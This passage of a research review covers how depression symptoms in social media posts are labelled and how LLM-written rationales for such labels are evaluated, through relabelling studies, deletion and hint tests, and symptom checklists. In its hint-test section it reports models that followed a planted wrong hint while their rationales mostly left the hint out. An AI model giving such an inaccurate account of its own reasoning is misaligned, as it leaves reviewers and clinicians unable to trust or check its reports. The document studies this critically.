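One of the three, a practising clinical psychology intern, relabelled 170 posts for anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. The intern used "mentioned" for posts that bring up the symptom without showing how long it has lasted or how strong it is, and "answerable" for posts with clear evidence of it. The intern also recorded whether each post was about its writer and highlighted the words that supported each positive label.

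Take this invented post:

> Cried on the bus again, everything feels so heavy. I can't be bothered with my sketchbook. My flatmate's worse, he used to live for football and now he won't even watch a match.

A crowd worker who followed the published sample would mark loss of interest "yes" because of the crying and the heaviness. Nobody using the label later could tell which words had prompted it.

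The intern would probably ignore the crying and highlight the sentence about the sketchbook. That sentence is enough for "mentioned" but not for "answerable", because the writer may never have enjoyed drawing. "I used to fill one a month, and now it does nothing for me" would be enough for "answerable". The clearest loss of interest in the post is the flatmate's, not the writer's. Highlighting the words can show whose loss of interest it is, which a single label for the whole post can't do.

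Even an "answerable" post may not show how often the problem occurred in the past two weeks, which the PHQ-9 measures. Milintsevich and colleagues suggest that a graded scale might suit this symptom better than a yes-or-no label.

### What the intern found

The original labels marked 81 of the 170 posts as showing loss of interest. The counts below are calculated from the rates Milintsevich and colleagues published.

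| | "Mentioned" | "Answerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Posts to which the intern gave this label | 38 | 12 |
| Original positives that the intern confirmed, out of 81 | 22 (precision 0.27) | 7 (precision 0.09) |
| Posts that the original labels missed | 16 | 5 |
| Agreement between the two sets of labels (kappa) | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Both kappas show agreement close to chance. The intern found no loss of interest in at least 52 of the 81 posts originally labelled positive, a minimum that assumes "mentioned" and "answerable" never overlapped. PRIMATE defines "yes" as meaning that the post answers the question, so "answerable" is the closer comparison, and the original labels did worse on it. Many of the wrongly labelled posts seemed to describe inner tension, a separate item on the Montgomery–Åsberg depression scale.

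In 18 posts, the writer was describing another person's symptom. Milintsevich and colleagues did not settle whether such posts belong in the dataset, but labelled them for loss of interest like the rest. Anyone who wants data only on the writers' own symptoms has to filter these posts out.

Only one person relabelled the posts, so it is unknown how far a second clinician would have agreed. Loss of interest is hard to define, and a more lenient reader might have accepted some of the 52. The intern did not examine the other eight symptoms, whose labels may be better.

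The choice of posts does not fully explain the low precision for "mentioned". Milintsevich and colleagues had set aside 200 posts for validation and picked the 170 on which DistilBERT had got at least one of the nine symptoms wrong, not necessarily loss of interest. Even if the original labels had marked all 30 remaining posts positive and the intern had agreed every time, precision would have been only 0.47.

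Researchers kept using PRIMATE, sometimes with repairs. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o to find the passages for each symptom, then keeping the outputs that expert clinicians accepted. The clinicians' agreement was 0.74. This filter should remove many bad labels, but it also removes the cases on which the clinicians and the model differ, which would test a detector hardest. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) uses a similar filter on a different collection. Its test set keeps 3,132 of 40,191 tweets, all with highly confident annotators.

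### A psychologist reads 1,484 posts

In *ReDSM5*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2025) had a licensed psychologist label 1,484 Reddit posts from DepreSym, an earlier collection of sentences labelled for the 21 symptoms of the BDI-II. The psychologist read each post in full, with the earlier tags highlighted, and marked the sentences that showed or contradicted one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, giving a short reason each time. "I'm sleeping fine" would therefore count as evidence against disturbed sleep, whereas never mentioning sleep would not.

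The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 posts, about a quarter of the total. Some of these may describe symptoms that only the BDI-II covers, such as pessimism. Others were probably mistakes, because the prominent words in this group include "vanguard", "cavern" and "empire", which Bao and colleagues associate with gaming, fandom and hobbies.

Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* that a "present" label on a sentence does not require evidence of duration, severity or impairment. The sketchbook sentence could therefore count as loss of interest in ReDSM5 even though it fails the intern's test for "answerable".

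Bao and colleagues trained four models to identify the symptoms in a post. Micro F1 pools all the labels, so common symptoms affect it most, while macro F1 gives each of the nine symptoms equal weight.

| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model using TF-IDF word values | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.49 |

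These scores are modest. The symptom detector that mistook sports banter for depression reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on the same collection, but its developers tested it only on sentences that contained a symptom. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* reports that only 9 to 13 per cent of the ordinary tweets flagged by the detector's first version contained any symptom language.

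Like the relabelled PRIMATE posts, ReDSM5 has the weakness of relying on a single reader. The highlighted tags may have drawn the psychologist's attention to some sentences and away from others. Bao and colleagues describe the taggers as three clinical experts, but Pérez and colleagues (2023), who introduced the collection in *DepreSym*, list one assessor with a background in psychology and two computer scientists.

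### Careful readers disagree too

DepreSym shows how much disagreement can go unseen when only one person labels the data. Its three assessors had to decide whether a sentence was about a symptom and revealed something about the writer's own state. On the first three symptoms, kappa between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.18 to 0.51. After they met to discuss the unclear cases and relabelled the sentences, the range for the whole collection was 0.58 to 0.65. Search systems had picked all 21,580 sentences as likely matches, but the assessors unanimously accepted only 11 per cent.

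Trained clinicians can also disagree about labels. In *ReDepress* (2025), three clinical psychologists marked patterns of thought in Reddit posts, such as rumination. Their agreement (kappa) on each pattern was between 0.17 and 0.39. They agreed much better (0.76) on whether a user had relapsed into depression, perhaps because that judgement drew on all of the user's posts.

Some disagreements arise because annotators don't follow the labelling rules. In the Twitter study, a researcher and a language model labelled the same 150 tweets using the same codebook, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.28. The researcher had often marked a tweet as symptomatic because of its emotional tone, or because it described somebody else, which the codebook excluded. After reviewing the 71 disagreements, the researcher agreed with the model's label in 47.

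A published kappa can also leave out the disagreement that matters most. *MATCHA*, the Chinese dataset, had 21 annotators and 38 symptom categories, but calculated agreement only where both annotators thought the post mentioned the category. If one saw a loss of interest and the other saw nothing relevant, the case didn't count, though the crowd workers and the intern often disagreed in this way.

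### The symptoms people write about

Both datasets give some idea of which symptoms appear in posts at all.

| Symptom | PRIMATE, share of posts | ReDSM5, share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 83% | 22% |
| Worthlessness | 84% | 21% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 37% | 11% |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 47% | 8% |
| Fatigue | 34% | 8% |
| Disturbed sleep | 19% | 7% |
| Trouble concentrating | 10% | 4% |
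| Change in appetite | 10% | 3% |
| Agitation or slowness | 26% | 2% |

PRIMATE's shares are higher partly because its posts all come from a forum where people ask for help with depression. The choice of forum can't easily explain the last row, where the symptom ranks in the middle of one list and at the bottom of the other. The PHQ-9 asks about agitation or slowness that other people could have noticed. Few posts are likely to report this, so the labels for this symptom deserve a second reading too.

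In ReDSM5, posts with any symptoms have only slightly more than one on average, whereas a diagnosis needs five. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAT*, cite earlier work with medical experts in which some symptoms rarely appeared in posts because of privacy. Searches do find mentions of appetite changes, however. The search systems behind DepreSym covered 3.8 million sentences, and the assessors unanimously accepted 103 of the results for appetite, compared with 260 for suicidal thoughts and 69 for agitation.

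People's posts may reveal symptoms they don't describe. In *Toward developing adolescent-centered machine learning methods to detect depression*, which reports interviews with Latino teenagers, a 17-year-old explained that a friend who posts at three in the morning probably can't sleep. A friend may be right about this because they know the person's habits. For a stranger, posting time is weak evidence, since it barely helped Eichstaedt's detector identify who was depressed.

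Developers have few examples of rare symptoms to work with. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, compared four ways to make a language model recognise the BDI-II symptoms in single sentences. The best F1 was 0.71 for crying, 0.29 for loss of interest and 0.05 for loss of energy. Loss of energy is hard to distinguish from tiredness, which is a separate item. Every method scored zero for loss of interest in sex, but the test contained only one example. Bao and colleagues conclude that the rarest symptoms need more labelled examples rather than better methods.

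The gaps also affect how a clinician should use a symptom checklist. Manduru and Domeniconi suggest that the clinician ask directly about any symptom the person's posts never mention.

### Grading a detector against the labels

Swapping the predictions and the reference labels doesn't change F1, so the intern's results also show how a good detector would score on PRIMATE. A detector that agreed with the intern about every "mentioned" post would score 0.37 against the original labels. DistilBERT scored 0.58, and a program that answered "yes" to all 170 posts would score 0.65, so a developer choosing among them by F1 would pick the program that always answers "yes".

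A high score is more informative when the labels are better. If a detector matched several clinicians on posts not selected for being easy, that would show that it identifies symptoms in text much as they do. A clinician could then reasonably use it to find the relevant sentences in a long history of posts. The score would not show that the model had relied on those sentences, or that the writer had the symptom.

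Questionnaires filled in by the people who wrote the posts come closer to testing whether they have the symptom. In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared systems that predict Reddit users' BDI-II answers from their posts. The best exactly matched 43 per cent of the answers in one eRisk collection and 35 per cent in another. Picking one of the four severity levels at random would match 25 per cent. Some of the mismatches may be due to people filling in the questionnaire carelessly. Tieleman and colleagues found that 7 per cent of their chatbot's users had given the same answer to every PHQ-9 item.

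Researchers could separate these sources of error if they had both self-reported symptoms and sentence labels for the same people. When a detector missed a symptom that someone had reported, the sentence labels would show whether the detector had overlooked it or the person had never written about it. BDI-Sen, the dataset behind the F1 scores for crying and loss of interest, has both for a group of eRisk users, but its test set has only 122 positive labels across 21 symptoms.

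## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a convincing rationale for almost any label. In a 2025 test on posts about depression, a language model rated the rationales of three commercial models as nearly perfect, yet those rationales included only 45 to 62 per cent of the passages that clinicians had highlighted. Neither the ratings nor the percentages show whether the quoted passages influenced the label. To find out, researchers have to change the input and run the model again.

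### Three scores for a rationale

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, collected 1,017 posts that suggested distress, averaging about 90 words. Clinicians highlighted the words that expressed symptoms and ticked the symptoms on a list of twelve: the nine in DSM-5, plus social withdrawal, hopelessness and sensitivity to rejection. No published figure shows how far the clinicians agreed with one another, so it is hard to know what score a second clinician would get.

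Bolegave and Bhattacharya then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each post showed signs of depression, and why. They used a short prompt containing only the list of symptoms and the post, and a longer one that added definitions and four worked examples. Gemini's replies to the short prompt didn't follow the required format, so the results for Gemini cover only the longer prompt.

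The final score combines three measures. Span recall is the share of the clinicians' highlighted passages that appear in the rationale, allowing for slight rewording. If a clinician highlighted "awake till four again" and "dropped out of the climbing club" in the student's post, a rationale that quoted only the first would score 0.5. A rationale that copied the entire post would score 1, because recall doesn't penalise quoting too much.

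Symptom F1 compares the symptoms named in the rationale with those the clinicians ticked. A program finds the symptoms in the rationale by matching keywords, so it might count "no sign of fatigue" as fatigue.

GPT-4.1 rates the coherence of a rationale from 1 to 5. It is instructed to consider whether the rationale is logical and concise, interprets the post's emotions accurately, and links phrases to symptoms correctly.

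| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence, out of 5 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short prompt | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short prompt | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

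The examples improved GPT-4.1's symptom score but lowered its span recall. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest that its rationales were longer without examples and so covered more of the post. If so, part of GPT-4.1's lead in span recall came from the length of its rationales.

One of their published examples shows a typical error. The post's author used to cope well and can now barely function. The clinicians marked five symptoms. With the short prompt, GPT-4.1 named four of these, missed trouble concentrating, and added fatigue and loss of interest, citing the remark about barely functioning as evidence for both. These are reasonable guesses, but the post doesn't mention tiredness or loss of pleasure. PRIMATE's crowd workers seem to have made similar unsupported inferences. This rationale would have an F1 of 0.73, well above the model's overall 0.55.

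### Where the best score comes from

The combined score gives symptom F1 a weight of 0.4 and the other two measures 0.3 each, after dividing coherence by 5. For Gemini, this gives:

0.3 × 0.569 + 0.4 × 0.626 + 0.3 × (4.934 ÷ 5)

= 0.171 + 0.250 + 0.296 = 0.717

Coherence therefore contributes about 0.30 of Gemini's 0.717, more than either comparison with the clinicians does. It adds almost the same amount to every model's score, so it raises all the scores without helping to choose between the models. If we drop it and rescale the rest, Gemini's score falls to 0.60 and the order of the five rows stays the same.

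GPT-4.1 rated its own rationales along with its competitors' and gave one set of its own the highest mark. This hardly affects the ranking, because differences in coherence change the combined score by at most 0.003. More worryingly, GPT-4.1 seems to have rewarded good prose. It was asked about the link between phrases and symptoms, but it gave nearly full marks to rationales whose symptoms often differed from the clinicians'.

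The researchers had selected posts that suggested distress, so the test also provides little evidence of what the models write about posts that contain no symptoms. Moderators would want to know this for posts such as a gloomy song lyric.

Developers have since replaced all three models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with their successors. Newer studies have examined related problems. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compared models' judgements of well-being posts with those of people from the writers' own community. When the models overestimated distress, their rationales tended to rest on one striking phrase or on an inference that the writer could no longer function. A model that made both errors might treat "This thesis is killing me" as evidence that a student had stopped working. *MiraMind* (2025) is a benchmark that scores both the intermediate steps of a model's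 reasoning about mental health and its final answer. Better steps would improve the rationales, but the rationales could still differ from whatever produced the answer.

### What the benchmark calls faithfulness

Span recall measures expert agreement, as this report uses the term, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya describe it as a measure of faithfulness. It compares the clinicians' highlights with the text of the rationale and does not use the model's label.

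A rationale about the student losing sleep and quitting the climbing club could therefore get a perfect score for span recall even if only the sentence about the sister had affected the label.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in another sense. Annotators judged whether the patient's own words supported each claim in a rationale, and whether the model had drawn the right inference from them. Both judgments are useful, as is agreement with clinicians. But neither study tested whether a model's labels depend on the passages it quotes, and a developer who reads that a model has a faithfulness of 0.57 could easily conclude that they do.

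### Deleting the cited words

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam rather than social-media posts, so the results are only a rough guide to how the models would explain a label of depression.

In the deletion test, each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10 to 12 per cent of these deletions changed the answer. That is about half the rate that Bolla and colleagues found when they removed clinical concepts from exam questions, though the two studies tested different models.

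As in Bolla's test, duplicated clues may explain part of the low figure. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also raises this objection. In the published example, the question mentions a baby's bacterial infections twice, so blacking out one mention removes almost no information.

Afolabi and colleagues' figures show that deletions harmed more answers than they improved. The researchers conclude the opposite, which, if true, would suggest that the stated reasons were justifications added afterwards. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Deletions turned right answers wrong 5 per cent of the time and wrong answers right 31 per cent of the time, so on average a deletion spoiled about 4.6 answers and repaired about 2.5. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.90, and the other two models lost more. Wrong answers are often close calls,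 so they probably change easily whatever the researchers delete, which would explain the higher rate of repair. The main finding doesn't depend on this argument, since most single quotations could still be deleted without changing the answer.

Deleting all the cited words together partly avoids the problem of duplication. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) did this for a classifier that detects unsafe requests to AI systems. Removing every cited passage lowered the classifier's confidence in the label "unsafe" by 0.44 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, so written explanations can pass a deletion test. To show that the cited words mattered more than the rest, researchers also need to delete the same number of uncited words and compare the drops in confidence.

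Deletion can also leave text that no person would write, and a model may respond to the broken wording instead of the missing information. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces words with fluent alternatives. On a collection of toxic posts, deleting a slur often left nonsense, and substituting a neutral term produced much better explanations. In the student's post, "Awake till four again" could become "Home at six again". "Slept like a log again" would be a poor choice because it not only removes the evidence of lost sleep but also adds evidence of good health.

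### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers introduce an influence themselves. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question stating that a particular option was correct. In one version, the line always named a wrong option.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 74% | 0% |
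| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.89 | 0.20 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.13 | 85% | 0% |

The wrong hint changed 72 to 82 per cent of each model's answers. The hint almost certainly caused those changes, so a rationale that gave only medical reasons left out the decisive one. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it equally often whether or not it did so. When the hint was correct, none of the rationales mentioned it.

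This is stronger evidence against the rationales than the deletion test provides, though it has limits. The researchers' program searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and could have missed subtler references. The prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention the hint. The hint was also blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may have treated it as a command. They ignored a less direct cue, rarely choosing B wrongly when the researchers placed the right answer at B in every worked example.

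Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. If a wrong hint does not affect a newer model's answer, there is no influence for the rationale to mention, and researchers learn little about how the model would describe an influence that did affect its answer.

Researchers could easily adapt the method to a platform. For example, they could run the same posts with and without the line "Two users have reported this post" in the prompt, pick out those whose label changed, and check whether the rationales mention the reports. No published study seems to have done this with posts about distress.

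The study by Afolabi and colleagues took its only posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 of these posts. The doctors scored ChatGPT's medical accuracy at 4.0 out of 5, against 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini, while the laypeople rated the three models much alike. The differences are uncertain with so few raters, but they suggest that how plausible an answer seems to a patient is a poor guide even to whether it is correct.

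### Supporting a risk level chosen in advance

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs competitions in which teams tackle the same problem on the same data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes one that used posts by 125 Reddit users in a forum about suicide. Experts had already rated each user's risk as low, moderate or high. The teams' systems received the posts and the ratings, and had to highlight the phrases that supported each rating and summarise the evidence for it.

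The two clinical psychology students who prepared the reference highlights also knew the ratings. Nobody had to decide whether a rating was right, and the organisers had left out users whom the experts considered to be at no risk. The task was therefore to find the best support for a rating already given. If an expert had wrongly rated someone as high-risk, a good system would have looked for evidence that made the rating seem reasonable.

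The team with the highest recall, SophiaADS, trained a classifier to pick out sentences that suggested suicide risk. When the classifier found too few, the team added the most negative sentences in the posts. Its recall was 0.944 but fell to 0.489 with a penalty for excess length, which suggests that it highlighted about twice as much text as the annotators did. Another team's recall fell from 0.910 to 0.197 with the same penalty.

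The measure for summaries was also lenient. A summary scored well mainly if it didn't contradict the experts' version, and a vague sentence such as "The user describes difficulties in several areas of life" contradicts very little. The best team scored 0.979.

One team, INF@UoS, trained its own classifier of suicide risk and used SHAP to find the words that affected the classifier's score. Those words could faithfully explain that score, but the classifier hadn't produced the ratings that the team was supposed to support.

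A harder competition would give the systems false ratings for some users. A system that produced equally persuasive evidence for "low" and "high" from the same posts would be of little use to a clinician who doubted the rating.

Chim and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't establish that the highlighted evidence explains a person's risk, and they write that a human expert should review it. The task meets a need, since a clinician who has already assessed a patient may want help finding the relevant passages in a long history. But a platform would mislead its moderators if it presented passages found this way as the reasons for a rating.

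### Prediction and evidence together

The following year's competition also required systems to produce the assessment. Teams had to rate the well-being of a post's author from 1 to 10 and highlight signs of healthy ("adaptive") and unhealthy ("maladaptive") states of mind (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*).

The teams that were best at finding evidence did not produce the most accurate ratings. The system with the highest recall for evidence (0.64) had an average squared error of 2.62 in its ratings. The most accurate ratings, with an error of 1.92, came from a team whose recall was only 0.43. Another team had the second-highest recall, 0.60, but its error of 6.61 was hardly better than the 7.30 for answering 7 every time.

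Some systems that used the extracted evidence to produce the rating did well, so connecting the two may help. But Tseriotou and colleagues repeat the earlier caution that the evidence can't be taken to explain the ratings. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest edition, which puts more emphasis on how people's states of mind change over a series of posts.

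The IEEE BigData conference ran a similar challenge in 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, arguing that clinicians can't easily trust a risk prediction without supporting evidence. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes the final rules. Systems assigned each Reddit post one of four risk levels, from "indicator" (no explicit mention of suicide) to "attempt", and extracted the phrases that supported the choice. They also identified which of 24 risk and protective factors the post contained. The risk level counted for 40 per cent of the score and the other two parts for 30 per cent each.

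Systems now lost marks for wrong verdicts, which the 2024 competition could not penalise. But the organisers scored each part separately against human labels, so a team could still use one model for the verdict and another for the evidence.

Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, took much the same approach and came third out of 53 teams, with a combined score of 0.778 against the winner's 0.795. Their system first predicted the risk level, and seven other models then used that prediction to mark the supporting words. The words were still chosen to support a given verdict, but here the verdict was the system's own prediction. The marked passages also influenced the risk assessment, because the system applied certain rules about risk only within them.

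Shelat and colleagues also found that giving a model written definitions of the 24 factors raised its factor score from 0.38 to 0.62. The same approach failed for evidence, where a model working from a written description scored 0.48 and one trained on the annotators' highlighting scored 0.78. The annotators' manual never specified which words justify a risk level, so models had to learn that from the annotators' choices, and a high evidence score shows that a system highlights much as those annotators did.

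To keep its outputs consistent, the system in *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automatically deleted any evidence it had found if it predicted "indicator", the label for posts that do not mention suicide. This prevented a suicidal phrase from appearing beside that label. But in tests the system wrongly predicted "indicator" for 37 posts that annotators had placed at a higher level. A reviewer would see a low rating and no evidence for all 37, when a quotation might have made them look again. Hu and colleagues recognise this drawback, and it was one reason they examined how to reduce such errors, which numbered 42 in an earlier version.

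### When checking the quotation is enough

Defenders of written rationales can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to know why a model picked out a post. If the rationale quotes a plan and a date, a moderator can find those words in the post, see that they are serious and act, whatever the model's true reasons were. The model then serves as a search tool. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) criticises stronger claims but accepts that plausible rationales can help people annotate text, summarise patterns and form hypotheses.

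This is a good reply when the reviewer reads the whole post and the quoted words are enough to justify the next step. It is much weaker when the rationale leaves out evidence against the label, as it could with this invented post:

> Haven't slept since Sunday, can't face anyone, I'm useless at this. Same every exam season. It'll lift on Friday and then we're all off to the coast.

A rationale could quote the first sentence accurately and list disturbed sleep, withdrawal and worthlessness. A moderator who read all three sentences would probably be less worried. A clinician who received ten such quotations from three years of posts could not easily tell what was missing.

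Systems seem more likely to miss reassuring evidence than worrying evidence. In the 2025 CLPsych competition, the best recall was 0.71 for maladaptive passages and 0.59 for adaptive ones. Prompts can ask for both kinds of evidence, as that competition did, but the reviewer may still get a fuller account of what is wrong than of what is going well.

A quotation also can't reveal an influence from outside the post. Suppose a school gives its software a student's diary and a note saying that a teacher is worried about the student. The software rates the student as high-risk, and its rationale quotes only the diary. The counsellor may think the teacher and the software reached the same conclusion independently, when the note could have produced the rating. The hint test shows this is a realistic danger, and comparing the quotation with the diary would not expose it.

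Reviewers may also find it difficult to check severity. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, three trained annotators examined 359 claims from rationales. They agreed moderately on whether the patient's words supported a claim, at 0.42 on a kappa-like scale. Their agreement on whether the model had judged the severity correctly was 0.04, and the researchers dropped that question from their final analysis. A reviewer can confirm that someone wrote about not sleeping since Sunday, but may not be able to tell from that sentence whether "severe" is the right label.

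An accurate quotation may not help the student contest the label either. If the mention of the sister's crying caused the flag but the rationale cites only lost sleep, the student can't deny writing about being awake till four, and has no reason to explain that the sister was the one crying.

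## Symptom checklists with quoted evidence

A written rationale can cite evidence that the label doesn't depend on. A symptom checklist partly solves this problem because the model only marks and quotes the symptoms, and a fixed counting rule chooses the label. Many researchers who want clinicians to be able to audit a detector propose some version of this method. In the most detailed test so far, nearly all the quotations from the larger models were genuine, but the counting rule missed most of the severe posts.

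### From marks to a label

In the PHQ-9 checklist that Chen tested, the prompt instructed the model to answer "absent" only if the post shows that the writer does not have the symptom, and "unclear" if the post does not mention it. The model never saw the severity labels.

Take this invented post:

> Third week of waking at five and staring at the ceiling. I'm eating fine, my flatmate makes sure of it. Read the same page of my notes four times today.

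A good checklist would mark disturbed sleep and trouble concentrating as present, quoting the post's first and last sentences as evidence. It would mark a change in appetite as absent and the other six symptoms as unclear. Two symptoms make the post "mild" under Chen's rule.

The checklist explains the label faithfully, because the label depends only on the number of "present" marks. If a clinician strikes out the mark for concentration, one symptom remains and the post is still mild. Why the model made each mark is less certain. The model could have marked disturbed sleep because of the post's general tone and then found a sentence to quote. A deletion test could show whether that happened.

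Chen used two large models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5, and a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a local computer. Between 97.7 and 100 per cent of the large models' quotations appeared word for word in the posts. For the small model, the figure was 92 per cent on one collection of posts and 81 per cent on the other. A program can find and reject the invented quotations, so even the small model's errors of this kind would do little harm.

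The checklist also gave more consistent labels than free reasoning, in which the model discusses the symptoms and then picks a label itself. When Chen ran the large models twice on the same 706 posts, 105 labels changed between runs for one model and 132 for the other with free reasoning, compared with 21 and 29 with the checklist. This is probably partly because the models found no symptom in most posts, and a rule that labels nearly every post "minimal" produces few changes between runs.

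### Checklist against free reasoning

Chen took 706 test posts from each of two Reddit collections, DepSeverity and DepSign. DepSeverity has four labels, from minimal to severe. DepSign has three (not depressed, moderate and severe), and its posts come from mental-health forums, including r/depression.

Chen set the rule's thresholds in two ways. The fixed thresholds came from DSM-5, with five symptoms for "severe". Chen chose the fitted thresholds by trying every setting on 600 labelled posts and keeping the best. The table shows the weighted kappa between each method's labels and the annotators'.

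| Collection and model | Label asked for outright | Free reasoning | Checklist, fixed thresholds | Checklist, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity, Qwen | 0.288 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| DepSeverity, DeepSeek | 0.219 | 0.504 | 0.423 | 0.526 |
| DepSeverity, Claude | 0.299 | 0.462 | 0.395 | 0.499 |
| DepSign, Qwen | 0.162 | 0.112 | 0.255 | 0.264 |
| DepSign, DeepSeek | 0.109 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.203 |
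| DepSign, Claude | 0.151 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.192 |

On DepSeverity, the fitted checklist scored highest for every model, but the comparison is unfair because the checklist was fitted to 600 labelled posts and free reasoning used none. With fixed thresholds, which also use no labels, the checklist scored below free reasoning for all three models. For the two large models, the fitted checklist's lead was small enough to be chance, and on DepSign they did slightly worse with the checklist whether Chen used fitted or fixed thresholds.

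Chen also used the same 600 posts to fit the free-reasoning method, by finding the best way to relabel its answers. For the large models, leaving the answers unchanged was best in three cases out of four, and the fitted checklist still had no significant lead. The data don't rule out a modest difference in either direction. Still, a comparison of a fitted checklist with an untrained prompt may largely measure the benefit of having labelled posts.

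The small model, Qwen, did benefit. On DepSign, its free reasoning labelled 526 of the 706 posts severe, while annotators labelled only 50 severe. Using the fixed rule cut this to 38 and more than doubled kappa. Most of this gain came from correcting the model's tendency to overestimate severity, because the gap was no longer significant once free reasoning had learned from the labels. On DepSeverity, the fixed rule still led by 0.109 even then, so marking symptoms may help a weak model in other ways.

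### Why counting misses severe posts

The next table gives the number of severe posts that each method placed in a lower class, because the kappa scores don't show which posts a method gets wrong.

| Collection and model | Label asked for outright | Free reasoning | Checklist, fixed thresholds | Checklist, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity, Qwen (of 56) | 29 | 34 | 56 | 43 |
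| DepSeverity, DeepSeek (of 56) | 16 | 42 | 55 | 49 |
| DepSeverity, Claude (of 56) | 33 | 41 | 55 | 49 |
| DepSign, Qwen (of 50) | 13 | 10 | 47 | 48 |
| DepSign, DeepSeek (of 50) | 9 | 16 | 42 | 49 |
| DepSign, Claude (of 50) | 17 | 19 | 42 | 36 |

DeepSeek had its worst kappa on DepSign when Chen asked it directly for a label, but it missed only 9 of the 50 severe posts. The fitted checklist nearly doubled that kappa but missed 49 of the 50. Only 7 or 8 per cent of the posts are severe, so a method can agree well with the annotators overall while almost never using the label "severe". Asking directly doesn't solve this, because DeepSeek then rates many milder posts too high.

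Two invented posts show how the count goes wrong:

> I don't want to be here any more. I've found someone to take the cat.

> Rubbish week. Slept badly, no appetite, shattered all day, can't concentrate on anything and feeling pretty low.

The rule rates the first post as mild because it shows only one symptom, thoughts of death, or two if the model also infers low mood. It rates the second as severe because that post lists five symptoms in a single sentence. A moderator with time to answer only one of these people should answer the first.

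If the first writer filled in a PHQ-9, the nine answers might be 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 22, which is in the severe band. The total is that high because the questionnaire covers sleep, appetite and concentration, which the writer didn't mention in a post about not wanting to live. On average, the large models found fewer than 0.5 symptoms per post on DepSeverity and about 2.3 on DepSign, well below the five that the rule requires.

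Chen confirmed that the counting causes much of the loss. In a further test, the models went through the nine symptoms line by line and then chose the label themselves. They missed 13 to 19 of DepSign's 50 severe posts. When Chen ignored their labels and applied the fixed rule to the same lines, the number of missed posts rose to between 37 and 44. The models must have been using information that the count leaves out, such as how strongly the writer put things. Chen's checklist records only whether a symptom is present, whereas the PHQ-9 grades each one from 0 to 3. Chen has not tested a graded version.

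Lowering the thresholds isn't enough to catch most severe posts. On DepSeverity, the fitted rule for the large models needed only three symptoms to classify a post as severe, yet 49 of the 56 severe posts were still missed. A longer questionnaire helps somewhat. With the 21-item BDI-II and the same fixed rule, the large models missed 30 and 26 severe posts on DepSign instead of 42, but with free reasoning they missed only 16 and 19.

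Giving each symptom its own learned weight and emphasizing the rarer labels during training worked better, missing between 14 and 26 of DepSeverity's severe posts, depending on the model. Kappa was lower than with the fitted count, presumably because there were more false alarms. A service mainly concerned with not missing someone in danger might accept that trade-off, and it could still audit the checklist.

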